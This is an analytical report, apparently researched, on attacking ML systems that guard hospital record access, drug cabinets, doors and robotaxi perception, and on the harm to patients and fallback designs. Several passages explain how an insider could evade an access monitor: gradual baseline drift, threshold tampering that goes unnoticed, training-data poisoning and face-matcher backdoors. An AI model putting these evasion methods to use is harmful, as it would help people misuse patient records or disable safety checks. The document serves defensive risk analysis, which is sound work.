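Poisoning the same monitor was much harder. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker powers they call unrealistic, including the use of any employee's account and knowledge of the following week's log. Even so, adding 100 false accesses to the training data had almost no effect on how often the monitor missed the improper access. Adding 10,000, more than a tenth of the week's log, raised the miss rate from 26% to 41%.

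A hospital that tested the poisoned monitor would have seen little wrong. The monitor's area under the curve, a common measure of how well a detector separates bad cases from good ones, fell only from 0.907 to 0.905.

Xu and colleagues suspect that poisoning failed partly because most patients leave within days, so the patients in the training data are often gone by the time the monitor is in use. They found some support for this in computer network logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the same servers appear week after week. There, 100 false entries raised the miss rate from 12% to 56%.

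Doors and drug cabinets, like servers, stay in place, so a monitor that learns who normally uses them might be easier to poison than one that learns who opens patient records. Neither experiment tested this.

Ordinary snooping in the training data did little damage. When Xu and colleagues added random improper accesses equal to 10% of the log, the trained network still caught 77% of new improper accesses. Misconduct that follows a pattern could be worse, because a model may learn to treat a habit shared by a whole department as part of the job.

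*From Simulation to Healthcare* describes a monitor that learns a baseline from past logs and keeps adjusting its alarm threshold to recent behaviour. This should reduce false alarms when workloads change, but it could also let an employee shift the baseline gradually.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when someone opens over 50% more records than in the previous week. An employee who goes from 100 records to 300 will set it off. One who increases by 10% each week never will, and after 12 weeks will be opening

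100 × 1.1¹² ≈ 314 records a week.

A monitor that compared each week with the original 100 would raise an alarm in the fifth week. Keeping an old baseline may not reduce accuracy much, since Xu and colleagues found that the time between training and testing made little difference. But their data covered only one year at one hospital, and Iqbal and colleagues note that researchers have not thoroughly examined how to monitor this kind of drift.

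### Would anyone notice that the monitor had become weaker?

Suppose staff make 100,000 accesses a day, of which 100 are improper. A monitor catches 90% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the others, producing 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. An attacker then tampers with the model so that it catches only 30% of improper accesses but still wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table compares this with a cruder attack that moves the alarm threshold, which also lowers the false alarm rate, here assumed to fall to 0.05%.

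| | Before the attack | Model altered | Threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| False alerts | 999 | 999 | 50 |
| All alerts | 1,089 | 1,029 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 3% | 38% |

The attacker's change to the model lowers the total by less than 6%. If alerts occur independently, chance alone gives the daily total a standard deviation of about 33 (the square root of 1,089), so a drop of 60 is unremarkable. Weekends and staff holidays probably change the total by more.

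Moving the threshold causes an obvious drop in alerts, but the privacy office might welcome it because a much larger share of the remaining alerts would be real. The office would discover the problem only if someone asked what had happened to the other 60 cases.

The number of confirmed cases is a better warning sign than the total number of alerts. If the office can review 50 randomly chosen alerts a day, it can expect to confirm about 29 cases per week before the model is altered and about 10 per week afterwards. It would probably notice the drop within a week or two if it keeps count.

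But 100 improper accesses a day may be too high a figure for some hospitals. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access in the first seven months of 2018, or about two a day. The true number of improper accesses may have been higher, because the system could have missed some. If the example above assumed two a day, the same 50 reviews would confirm one case every 11 days before the attack and one every 33 days after it. The office might need months to be sure that anything had changed.

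Small tests can hide this problem because they contain a high proportion of misconduct. Hoang simulated 500 sessions, 99 of them abnormal, in which staff opened records across several healthcare providers. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of the alerts were correct, which implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 normal sessions. The same false alarm rate would produce more than 4,000 false alarms in the 100,000-access example, and only about 2% of the alerts would be correct.

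### Face recognition at doors and workstations

A face matcher converts each image into a list of numbers, measures the distance between two lists, and accepts the person if the distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the matcher more likely to admit a stranger (false acceptance) and less likely to refuse the right person (false rejection). Lowering it has the opposite effect, so an intruder who can change this setting can cause either error.

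The risk of false acceptance also depends on how many faces the system compares. At a workstation, a nurse usually names her account and the camera compares her with one stored template. A door camera might compare a visitor with every employee. Suppose a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one template. In a hospital with 11,591 users, the number in Xu and colleagues' data, the chance of matching at least one is

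1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^11,591 ≈ 11%.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, and the formula assumes that each comparison is independent. The formula still shows why a matcher that works well for logging in could be a poor choice for an unattended pharmacy door, unless staff also present a badge so that the system compares their face only with the badge holder's.

An attacker could also put a backdoor in the matcher by poisoning its training data. In *Machine Learning 102*, Schorn (2023), of the security company NCC Group, demonstrates this with a small, simplified system that compares a badge photo with a new camera image. The poisoned data trained the system to give a false match. The demonstration is evidence that such an attack can work, but it doesn't show how often a commercial product would fail.

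When a hospital buys a finished matcher, its own staff have no chance to poison the training data. An attacker would probably need access to the supplier, or to a dataset the supplier uses, and could then affect every hospital that installed the product. The printed glasses described earlier work without that access, but a colleague nearby might notice them.

Simpler attacks are possible at enrolment, when the hospital stores each employee's template. If someone persuades or bribes an administrator to attach an impostor's face to an account, the matcher will accept the impostor even though it is working correctly.

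False rejections matter for security too. If staff log in 20,000 times a day and the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of them, 200 logins will need another method, such as a password. If tampering raised the rate to 20%, that number would rise to 4,000. The hospital would probably turn face recognition off, and an attacker with a stolen password would no longer need a matching face.

### Easier ways in

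Most people who want to see a record improperly don't need to attack a model. The Hospitalist (2023) reports that 23 emergency department security guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state allegedly used their own logins to view the records of 419 patients. The hospital paid $240,000 to settle the investigation. HIPAA Journal reports that a physician at another provider, Asante, opened the records of 8,834 patients without authorisation. Asante already had a system to monitor for such access, and said it was looking for ways to detect similar cases faster.

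A stolen password gives an outsider much the same opportunity. A model that scores the risk of each login might stop a thief who signs in from another country, but there are far fewer warning signs if the thief uses a hospital workstation during a normal shift.

The monitor is a weak deterrent even when it works properly. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a single improper access had a 25% chance of escaping without any disguise. If it was flagged, it joined more than 8,000 false alarms that week. A privacy office that reviewed 350 of them at random would reach about 4%, so the overall chance of catching the employee would be only about

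0.78 × 0.04 ≈ 3%.

A real office would start with the most suspicious alerts and watch the records of well-known patients more closely, which should considerably improve its odds of catching the misuse. Adding 50 covering accesses also invades the privacy of up to 50 more patients and leaves 50 more entries in the log, so it is not worth doing for one look at a neighbour's record.

Attacking the model makes more sense for someone who plans to misuse records for a long time, such as an employee who sells them. Each improper access adds to the risk of discovery, and weakening the monitor once could reduce that risk for hundreds of later accesses. The attacker would need write access or help from someone who has it, and a colleague or a patient's complaint might still expose them.

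Attacking the model could also be worth the trouble if the model itself controls access to a door or record. A stolen password may not be enough if the model then rejects the request because the user's behaviour looks wrong. So far, though, few models have this control.

An attacker who wants to shut many people out might target the model because locking accounts one at a time is slow, whereas changing a shared threshold or threat level could affect everyone who depends on it. An intruder with that much access could also lock staff out by disabling the login server, but that would be easier to recognise as an attack. If a tampered model refused one request in ten, staff might spend days reporting it as a fault.

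## What happens to patients when access is wrongly granted or denied?

Wrongly granting access usually reduces a patient's privacy, and wrongly denying it usually delays a clinician, but either can injure or kill a patient. There appears to be no study of patients harmed by a manipulated access model, so the evidence has to come from related problems, mainly staff misusing real logins, drug cabinets breaking down, and ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays).

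The scale below has five levels and, like the one for vehicles, is only a rough ranking.

| Level | Wrongful grant | Wrongful denial | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lost privacy or time | An employee looks up a neighbour's record | A nurse has to log in again | Strong, from everyday cases with no attack on a model |
| 2. Lasting distress or pain | A thief copies thousands of records | A painkiller arrives an hour late | Strong for theft, mostly anecdotal for delays |
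| 3. One patient injured | An employee steals drugs meant for a patient | A doctor prescribes without seeing an allergy | Moderate, from criminal cases and system failures |
| 4. One patient dies | An intruder changes a dose, or reaches a patient on a restricted ward | A critical drug or test result comes too late | One hospital investigation for delays, reasoning for grants |
| 5. Several patients die | An intruder changes many orders | Staff across the hospital lose access for days | Ransomware studies for denials, reasoning for grants |

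### When the wrong person gets in

Snooping is the most common wrongful grant, and most patients never learn of it. Large-scale theft is worse. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the 2015 breach at Anthem, an American health insurer, affected 78.8 million people's data. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, describe two smaller thefts that did more obvious damage. A criminal group stole photographs of undressed breast cancer patients from Lehigh Valley Health Network and published them. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. A privacy breach can therefore reach the fourth level even when it doesn't affect a patient's treatment.

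A compromised access model would normally expose fewer records than these thefts did. The hackers copied data in bulk, whereas an intruder wrongly admitted by the model would open records through the ordinary screens. At one record every ten seconds, day and night, viewing 78.8 million records would take 25 years. The thefts are a closer comparison if the model also decides who may export data or administer the system.

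Drug theft by staff, which hospitals call diversion, can injure patients directly. In 2013 David Kwiatkowski, a travelling hospital technician, pleaded guilty in a US federal court to stealing syringes of the painkiller fentanyl. He replaced them with syringes of saline contaminated with his own hepatitis C. Investigators caught him in 2012, after a cluster of infections at a hospital in New Hampshire. Patients he had infected in Kansas in 2010 found out what had happened to them only then.

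Improper record access can also last a long time. The Asante physician mentioned earlier opened 8,834 patients' records, which would take well over a year even at 20 improper records a day. Neither case involved a compromised model, so both show how long misuse can continue when the controls are working as designed. An employee who had also weakened the monitor could presumably continue for longer.

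Wrongly granted access would probably be most dangerous if someone used it to alter an order, because the nurse who carries out the order has no particular reason to doubt it. The closest evidence concerns honest mistakes during cyberattacks. Straw and colleagues report that clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, which risked toxic errors, and that laboratory staff received more specimens with wrong names and case numbers. But those staff knew that their systems were down and could take extra care. They would not know to do so for a false dose in a system that seemed to be working, although a pharmacist may still question it.

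There is even less evidence about intruders on restricted wards. Some staff feared for safety on high-risk psychiatric wards when an attack disabled the cameras. The door failures that Straw and colleagues describe kept staff out of places they needed to reach but did not let strangers in.

One fault can cause access to be both wrongly granted and wrongly denied. RecallCheck lists a recall of 33,589 drug cabinet systems whose door latches could fail. This could leave a door open, allowing someone to steal drugs, or delay a nurse who needed them.

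### One refusal at a drug cabinet

Almost every American hospital manages its drugs with automated dispensing cabinets, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. A nurse logs in and selects a patient and a drug, and the cabinet unlocks the right drawer.

Suppose an intensive care nurse needs a new supply of noradrenaline at 3:00 am to keep a patient's blood pressure up. The pump will be empty at 3:10, and the drug wears off within minutes. She normally works on another ward, and a compromised access model denies her access. The times in this table are invented, but most of the steps come from real hospital instructions.

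| Time | What the nurse tries | If the model refuses only her | If it refuses everyone on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Her own login, twice | Fails | Fails |
| 3:01 | A colleague's login | She has the drug by 3:02 | Fails |
| 3:03 | A cabinet on the next ward | Fails, unless someone there logs in for her | Fails if the same fault affects that ward |
| 3:05 | The ward's emergency stock | Works if it includes the drug | Works until the stock runs out |
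| 3:07 | Restarting the cabinet | Probably no help | Probably no help |
| 3:12 | Manual keys, after calling a pharmacist | She has the drug by about 3:25 | Works, but other nurses need the keys too |

The most important workaround is using a colleague's login. In *Nurses' perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey of two hospital units, 49 of 52 nurses in anaesthesia and surgery said that nurses took drugs under someone else's login every day, as did 14 of 29 in intensive care. When a nurse is wrongly denied access, this practice would protect the patient, but the log would name the wrong nurse. If refusals became common, the log would contain many such errors, and a monitor trained on it would learn from false data.

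Health PEI, the health service of Prince Edward Island in Canada, has written instructions for failures of its Pyxis cabinets. If the fingerprint scanner fails, the cabinet asks for a password. But if the model wrongly rejects a nurse, the cabinet might not ask her for a password, because it can't detect that error. Restarting the cabinet takes about five minutes and would probably load the same model.

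The cabinet's override doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets a nurse take a drug without an order on file only if her account already has access to that drug. Manual keys do work, because they bypass the software. Health PEI keeps them in a night room or the pharmacy, depending on the hospital, and staff must consult the on-call pharmacist before using them. According to a notice for a May 2025 recall, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), keys count as a protection only if they are readily available. In the example, the keys arrive about 15 minutes after the pump has run dry.

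If the model denies access to everyone on the ward, the patient therefore depends on the emergency stock. Southern Health, a regional health authority in Manitoba, advises staff to know where to find such stock, including emergency kits and cardiac arrest trays.

A rough calculation shows what a shared model does to these protections. Suppose a colleague's login, the next ward's cabinet and the emergency stock each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

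0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If one model controls every login, the first two fail together and the nurse depends on the stock alone. The chance of having no quick way to get the drug rises from 0.1% to 10%.

Most delays would do no harm. A patient can wait 20 minutes for a vitamin tablet, and often for an antibiotic, but not for a drug that is holding up their blood pressure.

Drug cabinets can fail without an attack. In February 2024 the manufacturer warned that some Pyxis cabinets might freeze or crash (FDA). A January 2025 FDA notice attributes another recall to insufficient labelling about delays in access to drugs, and RegDataLab's *Z-1120-2025 Class II Ongoing* (2025) puts the number of units at 193,067. That is the number of cabinets covered and doesn't measure how many patients waited. Southern Health knew of only two delays longer than 60 seconds in Manitoba in a year. A compromised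 model may still be more dangerous than these failures suggest, because a nurse who sees a frozen screen knows at once to go elsewhere, while one who is refused access may lose time checking her password.

### Missing allergies and late results

A doctor who can't open a record may treat the patient without knowing about an allergy or a current drug. In an abstract for an intensive care conference, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) studied an unplanned failure of the critical care record system at King's College Hospital in London. Staff moved 47 patients' prescriptions onto paper. The team later compared the paper and electronic charts and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy.

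The team had no comparison group, so some of these errors might have happened on a normal day. Pharmacists also double-checked some of the charts, which probably prevented other errors. Even so, copying prescriptions by hand can plausibly cause mistakes, and staff would have to do it if a model locked them out of the record. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

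The best-documented death linked to a delay followed the ransomware attack on 3 June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that King's College Hospital's trust investigated one unexpected death and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, which the trust attributed to the attack.

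The trust relied on a detailed review of one patient's care, with no comparison group. The review is reasonable evidence that the delay mattered, but it can't show whether the patient would have survived with a prompt result.

Counts of the other injuries changed over time. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reports that an official count in November 2024 included no severe cases, while data that Bloomberg News later obtained included two. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* puts the total a year after the attack at 170 cases: one severe, 14 moderate and 155 low-harm. The sources don't explain why the number of severe cases fell from two to one.

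The attack on Synnovis resembles a denied record in that doctors were there and able to treat patients but lacked information. But using it as a comparison overstates the harm, because the laboratory itself struggled to do the tests after the attack. An access fault would hide a result that already existed, and someone could phone the laboratory for it.

The effect of a subtly compromised model may resemble small delays that last for years. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study in the journal *Health Services Research* in which death rates among heart attack patients rose in the months and years after a hospital suffered a data breach. The researchers attributed the rise to security changes hospitals made afterwards. If they are right, ordinary login delays can lead to patient deaths. However, the cause is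 uncertain because a hospital that has had a breach may have other problems. The finding also concerns legitimate security measures rather than wrongful denials of access.

### When a whole hospital loses access

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), issued that day, reported that some hospitals noticed little or no effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere.

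Researchers writing in *JAMA Network Open* later estimated the outage's scale by regularly checking, from outside, whether hospitals' internet services responded. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 American hospitals had some interruption. More than a fifth of the outages affected services that patients use or depend on directly. The method cannot detect failures in drug cabinets or doors that run only on a hospital's internal network, and it does not measure injuries. The outage is therefore strong evidence that one supplier's update can disrupt hundreds of hospitals, but it provides almost no information about how many patients that would harm.

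Ransomware disrupts fewer hospitals at once but usually for longer. In *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, Van Alstin (2026) reports a count based on news stories and public announcements, and adds that hospitals did not report some of the incidents to the federal government. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

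The best estimate of deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of ransomware attacks to insurance claims from Medicare, the American public programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier manuscript of the study (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

The team compared patients who were already in hospital when the attack began with patients who had entered the same hospital in the previous five weeks but whose stay had ended before the attack. Comparing all patients before and after the attack would be misleading, because attacked hospitals turn ambulances away and so treat different people.

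That creates another problem. Sicker patients stay longer, so those still in hospital on any given date are more likely to die. To remove this difference, the team subtracted the same comparison at hospitals without an attack:

effect = (still there − already left)ₐₜₜₐcₖₑd − (still there − already left)cₒₘₚₐᵣᵢₛₒₙ

Each term is the share of patients who died in hospital. One comparison group was similar hospitals in the same state but a different referral region, so that patients diverted from the attacked hospital would not distort the result. The other was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

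| Comparison group | Average death rate | Increase during an attack | Approximate 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 | 38% |

The estimates amount to about one extra death in hospital for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were there when the attack started. They barely changed when Neprash and colleagues added or removed adjustments for age, illness and type of care, which suggests that differences between the patients do not explain them. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates fell slightly to 1.15 and 1.26 percentage points, and the 1.15-point estimate was then not statistically significant by the usual 95% standard.

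In the earlier manuscript, which had somewhat lower estimates, the team found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some attacks may have delayed the transfer of dying patients to a hospice or their home, so that more of them died in hospital without more dying overall. The 30-day figure also includes deaths unrelated to the attack, which could hide a real effect. The increase in hospital deaths is fairly solid, but the number of lives lost is less certain than the headline percentage suggests.

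Other studies disagree partly because they measure different things. One in Straw and colleagues' review compared years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in mortality. But if deaths rose by 34% for two weeks, the yearly total would rise by only

34% × 2/52 ≈ 1.3%,

which would be very hard to detect at one hospital.

The effect on neighbouring hospitals is also disputed. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already admitted there. But another study in the review found that survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Both findings could be right, because a crowded emergency department is most dangerous for patients who need treatment within minutes, and they are a small share of admissions. However, the second finding covers only one attack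 and one condition.

Research on WannaCry, which spread through the British health service in 2017, is harder to interpret. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the attack. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored 7.3 points higher on a standardised mortality index for that year. The attack lasted only days, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Another possible explanation is that hospitals with outdated computers were also short of money for other things.

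### How ransomware differs from a compromised access model

These ransomware figures probably overstate the harm from an access lockout of the same length. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals' Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack. Attacks have also disabled blood fridges, radiotherapy machines and anaesthetic equipment. A compromised access model would leave those machines running, although staff could do little with a scanner if they couldn't log in to it.

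Straw and colleagues used 184 Reddit posts alongside 59 published studies. In some of the posts, hospital staff described broken paging and door systems that stopped colleagues from reaching patients in emergencies, and some described deaths. A clinician on the team checked that each post was relevant, but anonymous posts can't establish what caused a death.

A subtle fault could still do more total harm than ransomware, because everyone notices ransomware. In the published study, patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). A model that refused slightly too many people might go on doing so for much longer.

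Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 access requests a day and a tampered model wrongly refuses an extra 1% of them, or 1,000. Suppose also that one wrongful refusal in 100,000 leads to a death, because the workarounds nearly always succeed. Over a year the expected number of deaths is

1,000 × 365 × 1/100,000 ≈ 3.7.

A ransomware attack on a hospital with 300 Medicare patients would cause about

300 × 1.27% ≈ 3.8

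extra deaths in hospital, by the lower of the two published estimates. The similarity is a result of the invented numbers, and the true risk per refusal could be far lower. Still, a small fault that lasts a year could do as much harm as a crisis that makes the news. It would also be much harder to recognise, since its deaths would be about three months apart and each would look like an ordinary delay.

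### Has anyone attacked a hospital access model?

Straw and colleagues searched studies published from 2004 to July 2026 and describe no such attack. They were looking for cyberattacks that affected care in general, so a small attack on a model could easily have fallen outside their review. The nearest public case is a disclosure by BD, which makes the Pyxis cabinets. Drug Delivery Business News' *BD hit with FDA warning related to Pyxis medication management* reports that the company found unauthorised activity related to Pyxis and another product line, Parata, then ended the access and added security measures. The disclosure confirms an intrusion connected with drug-dispensing products but doesn't show that anyone manipulated a model.

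The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Few hospitals let a model decide on access by itself, so there has been little to attack. Hospitals also record this kind of harm poorly. Some staff said managers had discouraged them from reporting problems during cyberattacks.

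## What should a vehicle or a hospital do when its model cannot be trusted?

A robotaxi company or a hospital may suspect its model long before anyone can prove an attack, and it has to keep operating in the meantime. Stopping is usually safe for one car, and refusing one doubtful login is usually secure, but both responses can cause harm when applied everywhere at once. If 3,000 cars stop together, they block roads, and if a hospital refuses every doubtful login, its nurses cannot get drugs out of the cabinets.

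An attacker may therefore only need to trigger the fallback, which can be easier than manipulating the model. If the Wuhan robotaxis stopped because they lost contact with the cloud, as 凤凰网科技 reported, an attacker could have stopped them by cutting that connection, without tampering with the driving model.

Hospitals often allow access when in doubt. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, contrasts this with most safety-critical systems, which deny access when in doubt. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (Rostad, 2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that in a crisis, having the information matters more than privacy. This rule protects patients, but it can also let an intruder gain access by creating doubt.

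Neither default is safe if an attacker can choose when it applies. A fallback works better if it relies on something the attacker has not compromised and is limited to the affected vehicles or wards.

### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or limping on

The engineering body SAE defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). But Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this is only the least risky state the car can reach at the time, and may still be too dangerous to accept. For example, the car may be able to do no better than stop in a motorway lane.

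Kröger and Brettin compare stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and "limping" (driving on with reduced capability to an exit or a parking area). They list cyberattacks among nearly 30 reasons for a car to abandon its trip, but do not analyse a poisoned model. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferences from what each option requires.

| Response | What the car needs | If only the network is suspect | If the perception model is suspect |
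|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and some idea of what is behind | A poor choice, especially on a fast road | Sometimes the only choice |
| Pull over | A reliable view of the next lane and the kerb, and a free space | Usually the best choice | Risky unless a separate system finds the way |
| Limp on | Most of the driving system, at lower speed | Reasonable for a short distance | Reasonable only with a separate or older model |

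A car that loses its network connection can still detect other road users, so several companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), rely on the vehicle to pull over by itself. This is how the companies describe their own designs, and the Wuhan cars evidently worked differently.

A suspect perception model is harder to deal with, because pulling over relies on that same model to find a gap in traffic. A car that may not detect cyclists should not cross a cycle lane to park. Braking in a straight line avoids crossing other lanes but may also be unsafe. In an earlier simulation by several members of Brettin's team, a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and they judged this response unsafe under their assumptions.

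Brettin and colleagues propose that a dedicated system perform the last manoeuvre, and that the car drive only where that system could bring it to an adequate stop. They illustrate the idea with one worked example and have not tested it on a road. The dedicated system would also need to detect its surroundings independently, because if it relied on the main model's object list, it would repeat the errors the attacker caused.

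A car may not detect that it needs to stop driving itself. A model with a backdoor can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so the warning would probably have to come from another onboard system or from the company. Remote staff face a similar difficulty because, as Kröger and Brettin note, their main source of information is the stopped car. Staff who suspect the model should look at the raw camera images instead of the model's list of detected objects.

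Moving a stopped car has risks too. The connection may drop halfway, the car may swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers used to the car being stationary may not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may sometimes have only unacceptable options. They based this on brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants, which is a good way to identify hazards but doesn't show how often they occur.

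A simple comparison can help a company decide whether to let its cars drive on. Suppose a suspect model has a chance h of crashing in each minute of driving, parking takes m minutes, and a car stopped in its lane has a chance s of getting hit. If the crashes are equally severe, driving on to park is safer when

m × h < s.

If parking takes ten minutes and stopping in the lane carries a 1% chance of a collision, driving on to park is safer only if h, the chance of a crash per minute, is below 0.1%. A model that ignores every obstacle would exceed that limit in any busy street. A model with a backdoor that needs a rare trigger would be far below it, so stopping the whole fleet in its lanes would be the wrong reaction to a suspected backdoor.

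Kröger and Brettin studied private cars, but they warn that a road shoulder may not have room for many vehicles from one fleet. A company can reduce this problem by removing its cars from the road in groups. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

### An independent collision check

The simple radar check suggested earlier would brake when something solid is within stopping distance, whatever path the driving model has chosen. For a car at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, that distance is

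d = vt + v²/2a.

A car that brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², after a 0.2-second delay needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 70 metres from 100 km/h. On a city street, the check has to cover only a short stretch of road. On a freeway, it has to assess objects much further away, where a sign beside a bend can appear to be in the lane. A simple check should therefore be more dependable in the city, although freeway crashes are more likely to be fatal.

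The check must also differ from the model it checks. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding identical units could not make failure extremely unlikely. The industry found that safety systems also needed diversity, such as backup diesel generators of different designs. The company should also update the check separately, or one malicious release could change both.

The main drawback is needless braking. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so a check with one false alarm every 10,000 miles would cause about 400 needless emergency stops a week. Each could cause a rear-end collision. An engineer can reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, but it will then miss more real obstacles.

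An attacker could exploit the check by putting something in the road that radar detects as solid. This would stop the cars that came across it, a much smaller problem than a fleet that cannot stop. The check also does not prevent dangerous behaviour on an empty stretch of road, such as running a red light just before another car arrives from the side.

### Limits on remote commands and remote staff

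Companies limit what remote staff can do partly in case someone misuses their tools. Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so the company says neither its staff nor an outsider can drive one remotely. Tesla says in its letter that staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and then cannot drive it faster than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training.

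These limits work well against a stolen staff login but less well against an attacker who has replaced the software that enforces them. The speed cap should therefore be in a part of the car that an ordinary model update cannot change. Strict limits also slow recovery, because a truck that cannot move itself or be moved remotely has to wait for someone to arrive.

Hiring enough staff to answer every car at once is unrealistic. In the earlier example, 70 staff needed 21 minutes to answer one request from each of 3,000 cars. Answering them all within two minutes would require 750 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Sorting the requests by urgency is much cheaper. If 150 of the cars had stopped in freeway lanes, the same 70 staff could answer those first, in about a minute. Kröger and Brettin also give such cars very high priority.

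A company can also reduce the number of requests. Zoox's letter says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. This should work when demand rises gradually, but it is less likely to work in a sudden surge, because the requests would come from cars already on the road. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help, so outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity they have.

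A drill would provide better evidence. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the law professor Matthew Wansley and his coauthors want robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. In one such exercise, half the fleet could request help within a minute while the connection to one staff centre is down.

### Break-glass access, step by step

Hospitals already have a way round a wrongful denial. Details vary, but break-glass access to a patient record usually works like this:

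1. The system refuses a doctor's request to open the record.
2. She selects an emergency option on the screen, and may have to enter her password again.
3. She gives a reason, either typed or from a list.
4. The system opens the record at once, without waiting for anyone's approval. Some systems open only part of it or set a time limit.
5. The system logs her name, the time, the patient and the reason.
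6. Someone later reviews whether she had a genuine need.

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a new design with the same essentials. Under Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14*, health organisations should follow up every emergency access as a nonconformity (a departure from normal procedure).

The review is the weakest step. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital where staff relied heavily on exceptions. It found that these were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

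Much of this use was probably routine. Hystad distinguishes true emergency access from an everyday exception, in which an employee picks a reason such as a colleague's request for advice. Hystad cites Rostad's work on eight hospitals in central Norway, where everyday exceptions made up about 17% of record openings and emergency access less than 0.1%. At one Oslo hospital, a third of the most frequent users of the everyday exception did not choose their reason deliberately.

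A hospital in Buenos Aires had much the same experience. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, analysed 20.5 million record accesses over a year, 15% of which required staff to give a reason. When staff typed their own reason, 52% of the entries were nonsense or unclear abbreviations. Staff also seemed to learn that selecting "patient under my care" took only two clicks.

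That 15% comes to about 8,400 accesses a day. If checking each one took two minutes, the hospital would need 35 reviewers working full time every day of the week. But if it reviewed only true emergencies, one person could do the work in half a day, because at the Norwegian rate a hospital with 100,000 accesses a day would have fewer than 100 emergency accesses.

Software can narrow down the rest. Hystad describes an Oslo pilot in which software screened about 7.3 million look-ups and gave 150 of them especially high scores, and clinic managers then pursued 29. The screening made the work manageable, but the figures do not show how much misuse the software missed. A hospital using such software would also be relying on another model that someone could compromise.

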